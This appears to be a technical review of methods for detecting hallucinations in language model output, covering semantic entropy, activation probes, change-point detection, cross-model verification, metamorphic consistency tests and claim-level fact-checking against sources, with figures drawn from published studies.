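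With five samples, SHADE raised the average AUROC from 0.671 to 0.694. With eight, the gain was only 0.006, and with ten, the uncorrected entropy scored higher, at 0.705 against SHADE's 0.694. SHADE still estimated the number of meanings more accurately with ten samples, so a more accurate measure of uncertainty is not always a better detector of wrong answers. *SENECA* (2026) reports more accurate entropy estimates from small samples on 72 artificial distributions, but operators should check whether any such method also catches more errors.

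### Probes and token-by-token detectors

A probe doesn't require resampling. It uses activations that the model already computes while writing, so running it adds almost no computation. One variant is trained to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, which avoids an overhead that *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts at five to ten times.

Studies differ on whether probes are more accurate than resampling. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the model's final activations. It averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network as the probe and chose the model layer that worked best. On errors that vary between samples, their probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.925 on SciQ, a set of science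 questions, against 0.882 for semantic entropy. It scored 0.908 when trained on trivia questions instead. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the studies, but an operator should still test a probe on questions unlike those it was trained on.

Probes can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. They treated each sentence as one step and averaged the activations over its tokens, with the last token counting about 2.7 times as much as the first. One probe predicts whether the step introduces an error, and a second predicts whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. The first probe's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 on three small models.

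The probes were weakest early in the reasoning, when a warning would be most useful. With a fixed threshold, recall on Llama 3.1 8B was roughly a third in the first third of the reasoning and over 80% in the last, by which point the model may have built many further steps on the error.

### How quickly can a detector react?

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, counts the tokens between the start of a hallucination and the alarm, because AUROC does not measure speed. Itkin treats the start as a change point, a moment when a stream of measurements begins to follow a different pattern. Factory inspectors have long faced the same problem. A machine can start producing faulty parts at any time, and they want to notice quickly without stopping the line unnecessarily.

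A standard solution is the CUSUM rule (for "cumulative sum"). Let $X_t$ be the measurements for token $t$. Let $p_1(X_t)$ be how probable they are inside a hallucination and $p_0(X_t)$ how probable they are in sound text. The rule keeps a running sum,

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right),$$

and raises the alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose $h=3$, and the logarithms for six tokens are −0.4, 0.3, −0.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4. The sum goes 0, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 2.1, 3.5, so the alarm comes at the sixth token. If the hallucination began at the fourth, the delay is two tokens. Because the sum never falls below zero, a long stretch of sound text does not build up credit that later evidence would first have to cancel.

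Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Itkin trained a recurrent neural network to supply the evidence. The network carries information forward from token to token and takes 33 measurements per token as input, including text statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities. Unlike a probe, it does not need activations, so it also works for models that an operator rents. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Itkin set the thresholds so that each detector averaged one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens.

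| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start | Share of starts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations. The delays leave out missed hallucinations, so a detector that caught only the easy cases would look fast. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the gain over the linear score came from judging each token better, and the running sum contributed only about 4.5 tokens of it.

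The average hallucinated passage in this collection is only about 11 tokens long, so with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens, the typical false statement is complete by the time of the alarm. A service could wait to show the latest few dozen tokens, but it would still have to handle false alarms. The answers average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one for every correct answer. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of correct answers would require a rate per token about 120 times lower, and a stricter threshold would catch even fewer hallucinations.

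In theory, the delay could be much shorter. Itkin estimates from the 33 measurements that each hallucinated token supplies 3.5 nats of evidence. If so, the shortest possible average delay at this false-alarm rate would be about $\ln(100)/3.5$, or 1.3 tokens. But neither retraining the network with a different objective nor adding measurements from resampled answers brought the delay any closer to this minimum. Itkin suggests that activations might supply better evidence, but using them would again limit the method to models whose internals the operator can read.

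### Errors that repeat

The main weakness of resampling is that it misses self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. In a University of Oxford press release about the 2024 study, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) describes a model that answered "baseball" all three times it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although Noto is a footballer.

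Tan and colleagues define self-consistent errors strictly. They take the model's answer at temperature zero and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent when all 15 samples mean the same thing and inconsistent when even one differs. They then test how well each kind of check separates the two kinds of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

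| Check | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall to 0.46 is partly a consequence of the definition. If the samples for a wrong answer always agree, its entropy is 0, and no correct answer can score lower. If, say, 92% of correct answers also score 0 and a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.46. Darshan and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, so they sorted the errors by whether the answers agreed and then scored them with other measures, such as how much the full texts differed in vocabulary. The gap between the two kinds of error shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 but remained for all four models on all three question sets.

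The drop in the probe's score from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because the probe doesn't use the other samples. It suggests that when a model repeats an error, its activations also look more like those for a correct answer.

How much this matters depends on how many errors repeat. Darshan and colleagues drew three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two gave the same wrong answer. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations for three of their models, but 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. An operator therefore needs to measure the share for the model in use.

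Resampling may also expose a smaller share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones on a set of questions, and a larger model makes 50 and 100, resampling could expose at most three quarters of the small model's errors and a third of the larger model's.

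The BNY study by Pawar and colleagues is consistent with this. With GPT-5.4, the newest of its four models, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions. All samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the set. The 99% probably overestimates repeated errors, because the team grouped answers by a general measure of textual similarity, which can put two amounts that differ by one digit in the same group. On the set with 99%, which consists of financial summaries full of similar names and figures, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49. A variant that used the same similarities without forming groups scored 0.75, so the samples must have differed in some way that the grouping hid. An operator whose answers depend on dates and amounts should compare those directly.

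Raising the sampling temperature does not reliably improve hallucination detection. When Pawar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.2, the AUROC of a combined detector rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on one set of questions but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on another. Adding token probabilities helped more often. When all samples agreed, uncertainty in the token probabilities was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven sets. The best method overall was a classifier trained on both sample agreement and token probabilities, which came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons. It must be trained on labelled examples from the operator's own field. The ranking is uncertain because each question set had at most 200 items.

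### Using a second model

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer across samples, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A second model can therefore expose many errors that comparing the first model's own samples would not reveal.

The simplest check is to ask both models and compare their answers. But a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, and a weak second model will cause many false alarms by getting easy questions wrong. Tan and colleagues instead give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average,

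$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_M+\lambda\,s_V,$$

where $s_M$ comes from the probe on the model that wrote the answer, $s_V$ comes from the probe on the verifier, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ on a separate set of questions. The verifier only has to read the answer once, so this is much cheaper than drawing more samples.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, a large Llama verifier alone reached 0.874, compared with 0.825 for the probe on Qwen itself and 0.879 for the two together. Someone using a closed model, whose activations they can't see, can therefore run an open model as the verifier with little loss in AUROC.

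These figures come from trivia and science questions and from models released in 2024. Models trained on the same web pages may share more errors in other fields, especially if a misconception or an outdated rule is common online. An insurer could estimate the overlap by collecting wrong answers that its assistant gives repeatedly and counting how many the second model also repeats.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

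In a long answer, a false claim becomes part of the text that the model continues. If a biography wrongly says that a scientist studied in Vienna, the model may go on to name a Viennese supervisor and a Viennese prize. These inventions are plausible continuations of the first error, so the model's uncertainty can fall even as the answer gets worse.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested this in July 2026 on four small Qwen3 models, using Claude with web searches to check the claims in their long answers. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in each run of false claims with those that followed directly. The follow-on claims were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858), and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A threshold chosen to catch first errors will therefore catch a smaller share of the later ones, but the comparison covers only false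 claims, so it does not show what share a monitor would miss at a particular threshold.

The study also found that one false claim makes the next more likely, and that this effect grows with model size. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 8% more likely to be false after a false claim than after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 71% more likely. A monitor that flags one claim in a long answer should therefore also send the next few for checking, even if their scores are low. It may also help to ask about each of them in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier false claim isn't in the prompt.

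## How can contradictions be found when the right answer is unknown?

Asking the same question several times misses any error that the model makes every time. Rewording the question can sometimes expose such an error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked a chatbot "Is 3691 a prime number?" three times. It answered no each time and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. But when they asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it answered yes. A reader can tell that one of these answers must be wrong without knowing that 3691 is prime.

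The rule that the two answers should agree is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

$$R_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n)),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to question $x$. If the questions are related as $R_i$ describes, the answers must be related as $R_o$ describes. In the prime number example, $R_i$ is "both questions mean the same" and $R_o$ is "both answers mean the same". The rule has to hold for every correct system. As Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, a violation then reveals a fault even if nobody can say what the right answer is.

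### Five relations for factual questions

| Relation | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is 3691 prime?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and itself?" | One yes and one no |
| Negation | "An albatross is an organism" and "An albatross is not an organism" | "True" to both, or "false" to both |
| Inversion | "Is town A north of town B?" and "Is town B south of town A?" | One yes and one no |
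| Transitivity | "Is A older than B?", "Is B older than C?" and "Is A older than C?" | Yes, yes and no |
| Double negation | "Cats are mammals" and "It is not the case that cats are not mammals" | One "true" and one "false" |

Each relation can cause false alarms if the tester applies it carelessly. When a question is paraphrased, "yes" and "no" can sometimes be consistent answers. A model that answers yes to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" should answer no to "Is pi at least 3.2?". Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model compare question-answer pairs. Their full method also puts the questions to a second model. On two sets of open-ended questions, it reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, 14 and 7 points higher than resampling the original question did.

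Negated questions are ambiguous in English. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, report that Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". A person who answered yes to the second question might mean "yes, it is one". A safer test presents two statements and asks whether each is true.

Inversion needs the correct inverse. If Kim is Alex's sister, Alex may be Kim's brother, so "Alex is Kim's sister" need not be true.

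Transitivity fails when a general statement has exceptions. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering model, Macaw, whose answers were that a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but a sparrow does not have feet. The last answer is wrong. The answers that a penguin is a bird, birds can fly and penguins cannot fly follow the same pattern, but all three are reasonable.

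### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an operator gives a model 100 statements and their negations, and it answers "true" to both for 12 of the pairs. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so at least 12 of the 200 answers (6%) are wrong.

This is only a lower bound. If the answers in each of the other 88 pairs are consistent, they are either both right or both wrong. If both are wrong in $k$ of those pairs, there are $12+2k$ wrong answers in total, which is anywhere from 12 to 188, so the true error rate could be as high as 94%.

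A model can be consistent and wrong about everything. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine one that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Some evidence also suggests that greater consistency does not make real models safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgements matched their earlier answers more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-confirmed list. Ten models are a small sample, and the correlation does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Still, a low rate of self-contradiction is not enough reason for an operator to choose a model.

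Adding up contradictions can also overstate the number of errors, because one wrong answer may conflict with many right ones. Counting only contradictions that share no answers gives a lower bound on the number of errors. Alternatively, a program can look for the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent.

Lin and colleagues use the second approach for questions about order. For each answer, they draw an arrow from the earlier item to the later one, so a contradiction appears as a loop. No known method quickly finds the smallest number of answers that must change to remove every loop in a large set, so their program sorts the items and counts the arrows that point backwards. This count can be higher than the minimum, so it measures inconsistency but is not a guaranteed lower bound on errors. For the dates of 20 items from ancient history, the score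 was 13.7% for GPT-4o, 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.9% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 2% on the relative positions of US states.

### Deciding which answer is wrong

Suppose a museum's assistant says that painting A is older than B, B is older than C, and C is older than A. Changing any one of these answers removes the contradiction:

- If the first is wrong, the order from oldest to newest is B, C, A.
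- If the second is wrong, it is C, A, B.
- If the third is wrong, it is A, B, C.

Alternatively, two of the answers may be wrong. The three answers alone give no reason to prefer any of these explanations, so the operator needs more evidence, such as the model's confidence in each answer or its answers to related questions.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, use both. BeliefBank stores each answer with a weight based on the model's confidence, and each logical rule with a weight for how strictly it should apply. A program called a constraint solver then chooses which answers to change so as to minimise

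$$\text{cost}=\text{weights of changed answers}+\text{weights of broken rules}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, Macaw's output was that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose "plant" and "tree" each have a weight of 0.9, and "vertebrate" has a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that the rules "no plant is a vertebrate" and "every tree is a plant" each have a weight of 1.

| Answers rejected | Cost of changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
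|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Vertebrate" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Plant" | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| "Plant" and "tree" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver rejects "vertebrate", which is correct. "Plant" survives because "tree" supports it.

The researchers tested this on about 12,500 simple statements about animals and plants. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure:

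$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macaw accepted 98% of the true statements (recall), but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true (precision). For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 69% to 86%. It also raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 73% to 96%.

The solver can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked such traits to being a cat, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver reversed it. This made the answers more consistent but less accurate.

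BeliefBank needs people to select and check its roughly 2,600 rules. ConCoRD, a system by Mitchell and colleagues, avoids this by using an entailment model to find the rules. It takes several possible answers to each question, turns them into statements and uses the entailment model to identify which statements support or contradict each other. In one example, the language model's most likely answer was Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. The entailment model detected the conflict, and the solver changed the capital of Afghanistan to Kabul.

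ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying their odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for an answer. For each conflict in the combination, it multiplies the score by one minus the entailment model's confidence in that conflict. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Georgia and 0.55 as the capital of Afghanistan, with Kabul at 0.45, and the entailment model has 90% confidence that the two Tbilisi answers conflict. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores $9\times1.22\times0.1=1.1$. Choosing Tbilisi and Kabul scores $9\times0.82=7.4$, so the solver selects that combination. The full version also has a setting for how much weight to give each model.

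On the animal and plant statements, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a Macaw model from 0.83 to 0.91. With the hand-checked rules instead, the answers satisfied slightly more of those rules but F1 was only 0.86, so the most consistent answers were again not the most accurate.

These gains were achieved with an old model that made many obvious errors, in a field where simple rules connect most of the facts. Fewer such rules connect the facts in an insurer's policy. If two answers about a deadline conflict, checking the policy is more reliable than having a solver choose between them.

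### MetaQA: testing reworded versions of an answer

A live monitor starts with an answer that the model has already given. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, present MetaQA, which creates related statements from that answer and checks them with the same model:

1. The model gives a short answer in a full sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
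2. It rewrites this as several sentences with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball."
3. It judges each sentence separately, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the sentence is true.
4. A program scores the verdicts. A "no" to a synonymous sentence or a "yes" to an opposite one counts as 1, "not sure" counts as 0.5, and the verdicts that agree with the original answer count as 0.
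5. The program averages the scores and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

Suppose there are five synonymous and five opposite sentences. The model rejects two of the synonymous ones, accepts three of the opposite ones and gives an uncertain verdict on a fourth. The score is $(2+3+0.5)/10=0.55$, so MetaQA flags the answer. Judging the sentences separately matters because a model given its earlier verdicts may make later ones match.

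Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which resamples the original question, using F1 to measure how well each method finds hallucinations. They used 1,582 questions from three collections. In one of these, TruthfulQA, they first updated 238 entries whose lists of correct answers were incomplete or out of date. With the small model Mistral-7B, they report an average F1 of 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, though the averages in their results table are slightly different, at 0.427 and 0.229. With GPT-4o, the figures were 0.584 for MetaQA and 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT.

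MetaQA was clearly better in this comparison, but its F1 score of 0.435 is low. With Mistral-7B, its average recall was 33% and its precision was 62%. At those rates, it would catch 33 of 100 hallucinations and raise about 20 false alarms. On the HotpotQA questions, 51% of Mistral's answers were hallucinations, so a useless check that flagged every answer would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 51% and an F1 of 0.68, higher than MetaQA's 0.50.

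MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT also depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 for both methods in the main comparison. Across thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, MetaQA's F1 was between 16% and 80% higher. An operator who mainly wants to catch errors could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. But MetaQA cannot catch an error if the model labels it correct in every wording, and the model can also write the opposite sentences incorrectly.

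### ConFactCheck: asking again about key facts

Longer answers contain several facts, and a single score for the whole answer does not show which one is doubtful. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes ConFactCheck, which checks each key fact separately. Suppose an answer reads "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006." A language tool marks the names and numbers, and a small model writes a question for each, such as "In which years did Argentina win the World Cup?" The original model or another one answers these questions without seeing the original answer. In the paper's example, the model answered 1978, 1986 and 2022. A judge model compares the two lists and reports that the years do not match.

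ConFactCheck then runs a second check on the facts that match. It examines the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the model answered the question again. If they are nearly equal, the model was choosing between several options, and ConFactCheck flags the fact despite the match. This can catch some matches that occurred by chance, but it requires access to token probabilities.

ConFactCheck's main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls than methods that draw many samples. Its accuracy is similar to SelfCheckGPT's. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on four datasets with two models, using the area under the precision-recall curve. ConFactCheck scored higher than the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a judge in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. On the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues used, it scored 0.86 with Llama 3.1 8B,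 compared with 0.92 for SelfCheckGPT.

A question can hide an error by assuming the claim it is meant to check. If an answer invents a prize and says that a chemist won it in 1994, the question "In what year did the chemist win the prize?" assumes that the prize exists. A model may repeat 1994 because that year appears in other facts about the chemist. Also asking "Which prizes did the chemist win?" would help, because that question doesn't assume that this prize exists.

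### How often does a violation reveal a real fault?

Cho and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with a tool called LLMorph. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Each test compared a model's answer to an original text with its answer to at least one altered version. The models answered questions about a passage, judged entailment, rated sentiment and identified how two people or things are related. On average, the answers violated the relation in 18% of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

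The researchers then read 967 of the violations and judged that 62% showed a real fault. The rest were false alarms, which had three main causes:

- The program changed the question too much. One relation adds spelling mistakes, and it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?".
- The program that compared the answers did not recognise that they meant the same, for example when both said in different words that the answer was unknown.
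- Both answers were right. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Rerunning a failed test does not separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations that people had read, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms appeared in all ten runs. A misspelled question is likely to cause the same false alarm each time because every run repeats the misspelling.

Many errors also caused no violation. In about 37% of the tests, the answer to the original text disagreed with the stored answer, and the relations caught only about a quarter of these cases. For questions about a passage, they caught about one in eight. These shares are approximate because the program that compared the answers also made mistakes. They still fit the lower-bound argument, since a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the altered one wrong in the same way.

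In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested which logical changes to a question cause models to make errors. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with an original and four reformulations, and ran them on several models in April 2026, before the release of GPT-6. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If every version were as easy as the original and errors were independent, the second figure would be about $0.989^5$, or 95%.

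Changing only the wording caused few errors. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and a passive-voice version right in 98.7% of cases. This fell to 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". With more reasoning, the share of families in which GPT-5.4-mini got every version right rose to 85.4%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%.

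Gu and Chen call this share "consistency", but it measures more than contradiction, because every answer has to match a stored one. This matters for the larger GPT-5.4, whose share was 86.6% both with and without extra reasoning. Reasoning raised it from 50% to 94% on questions with several negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" questions, GPT-5.4 replied "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 that did have an answer. These replies were wrong, but a model that replies "yes" to one version of a question and "cannot be determined" to another is being too cautious rather than contradicting itself, so an operator should count such cases separately.

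A failed reformulation is weak evidence that the original answer is wrong. GPT-5.4-mini failed on 39.7% of the families but got the original question wrong in only 1.1% of them, so in at least 97% of the failed families the original answer was right. A monitor that withheld an answer whenever a reformulation failed would mostly withhold correct answers. Changes that the model handles reliably, such as simple paraphrases, make more sense for live checks. Double negations are more useful in a release test for systems whose documents contain them, as insurance exclusions often do.

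### Contradictions within one answer or conversation

A program can look for contradictions within a single long answer, without any follow-up question, by splitting the answer into claims and giving each pair to an entailment model. The number of pairs grows quickly, because $n$ claims make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. An answer with 20 claims has 190 pairs, and if the entailment model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of them, there would be about two false alarms per answer. Comparing only claims about the same person, object or amount helps by reducing the number of pairs.

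Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, so several kinds of harmless difference can look like contradictions:

- Dates: "The deadline was 14 days" and "The deadline is 30 days" can both be true if the policy changed.
- Units and rounding: a distance of 5 miles is also about 8 kilometres.
- Periods: a company can have revenue of $2.1 billion in one quarter and $8 billion over the year.
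- Conditions: a policy may require the customer to pay the first £250 of a theft claim but the first £500 of a flood claim.

A program can avoid many of these false alarms by recording the subject, property, value, unit, date and conditions of each claim. It then converts the values to the same unit and compares them only if the other details match. If the answer leaves out a date or condition, the program should report a possible contradiction instead of a definite one. These cases are still worth reading because the omission may mislead a customer.

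Kassner and colleagues report an exchange in which a model agreed that oxygen is colourless, then said that it is blue. The model also said that plants produce oxygen and that the gas they produce is green. "Colourless" and "blue" can both be true, because oxygen is colourless as a gas and pale blue as a liquid. "Green" conflicts with "colourless" because both describe the gas. To find this contradiction, a program has to work out that "the gas plants produce" means oxygen, so comparing only sentences that contain the word "oxygen" would miss it.

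Such distinctions are hard even for good judge models. Wang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 2,500 answers, and only 54% of the contradictions it reported were real. They then used the judge to check 25 models' answers to 2,415 difficult prompts with images. It reported contradictions in 0.75% of GPT-5.5's answers without reasoning and 0.14% with reasoning. The prompts were chosen to provoke faults, so everyday rates are probably lower. The differences are also small enough that the judge's mistakes could affect the comparison.

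In a conversation, new information can change the correct answer. An assistant may say that a policy covers a stolen bicycle, then say that it does not after the customer mentions leaving the bicycle unlocked. These answers are consistent if the policy requires a lock. A test for contradictions therefore needs the customer's messages as well as the assistant's, and it should judge each answer by the facts the customer had given up to that point.

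A model may also explicitly correct the deadline it gave earlier from 30 days to 14. This resolves the contradiction, but one of the two statements was still false. The customer may already have relied on the first, and the correction may be wrong, so the operator should check both against the policy.

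## How is a long answer checked claim by claim against sources?

If a source is available, a program can check each claim in an answer against it instead of looking for disagreement between answers. Later tests follow the design of two systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024). FActScore splits a biography into facts and computes the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, 2026). SAFE covers other subjects too and searches the web for evidence. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HALLUHARD*, 2026).

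### One answer, step by step

Oukelmoun and colleagues give an example in which a model summarizes a news article. According to the article, a city council approved a transit plan that allocates $4.2 million to extend the light-rail line by three stations. Mayor Lena Ortiz said the expansion would shorten commutes, and council member David Hsu voted against it. The council also set aside $800,000 for upgrades at existing stations. The model's summary, slightly reworded, is: "The council approved a $4.2 million transit plan to extend the light-rail line. Mayor Ortiz opposed it. The new stations will have underground parking."

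The program first splits the summary into claims. The first sentence contains at least three: the council approved a plan, the plan costs $4.2 million, and the plan extends the light-rail line. Splitting can change the meaning. In the full sentence, the $4.2 million clearly refers to the rail extension, but the separate claim "the plan costs $4.2 million" may be false, because the plan could also include the $800,000. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that splitting too finely sometimes harms fact-checking. The model that does the splitting can also correct an error without being asked, for example by writing that Ortiz supported the plan. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore instruct it to copy every claim exactly, even an implausible one.

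Each claim then has to make sense by itself, so "Mayor Ortiz opposed it" becomes "Mayor Ortiz opposed the city's transit plan". A program that guesses the city's name may search for a different Mayor Ortiz. According to *TriQua* (2026), SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the plan", while a system called VeriScore concentrates on adding missing times and places.

SAFE also drops claims that it rates as irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection that this removes many checkable claims. If the user asked only how much the council would spend, SAFE might drop the claim about the mayor, and the summary's score would be too high.

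The program next looks for evidence. Here it has the article, but SAFE would have only the short extracts returned by a search engine. If the extract contained only the article's opening sentence, it would support the council's approval but not the $4.2 million, and SAFE would mark a true claim as unsupported. Verdicts can also depend on which source the checker receives, as they did in earlier work mentioned in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026).

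An entailment model or judge model now labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The parking claim is undecided, because the article does not mention parking. Oukelmoun and colleagues treat the claim about the mayor as contradicted, because Ortiz spoke of shorter commutes. But a mayor can acknowledge a benefit of a plan and still oppose it, so a strict reader would choose "undecided".

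Finally, the program calculates the share of claims that are supported. If it split the first sentence into three claims and found them all supported, three of five claims pass and the summary scores 60%. If it kept the first sentence whole, one of three claims passes and the same summary scores 33%.

Averaging can also hide a serious error. An answer with 19 supported claims and one false claim scores 95%, even if the false claim is about the dose of a drug. The alternative is to flag an answer if any claim fails, but then a single mistake by the checker is enough to flag a correct answer. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag $1-0.97^{20}$, or 46%, of answers that consist of 20 true claims.

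### What later systems changed

Several successors try to reduce the number of searches. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact (2025) extracts claims from larger blocks of text and skips the search for claims that a model can judge with confidence. For the other claims, it collects longer passages than SAFE's extracts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a check of this kind with a confidence threshold of 0.995. Even at this threshold, a false claim can pass without a search if the checking model makes the same error.

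Other systems check whether an answer leaves out facts it should include. FActScore gives a perfect score to an answer that consists of one true claim, however much it omits. VeriFact (2025) therefore also builds a set of facts that a good answer should contain, to measure how many of them the answer includes.

The step that splits an answer into claims also needs testing. Claimify, a framework from 2025, checks whether the answer implies each claim, whether each claim is clear without the rest of the answer, and whether the claims cover everything that needs checking. An operator can have a person check a few dozen split answers for the same three things.

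Scores from different systems are hard to compare because each system may use a different model to split answers into claims and judge them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* ran four claim-checking methods with GPT-5.4 for every step, so that differences between models could not affect the comparison. An operator who replaces the judge model should score the old answers again with the new one, as with a change of question set.

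### Counting wrong claims or wrong answers

OpenAI counted errors both ways for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A judge model with web access extracted claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and looked for minor and major errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. The models, which could also browse the web, had these results in OpenAI's chart:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
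|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

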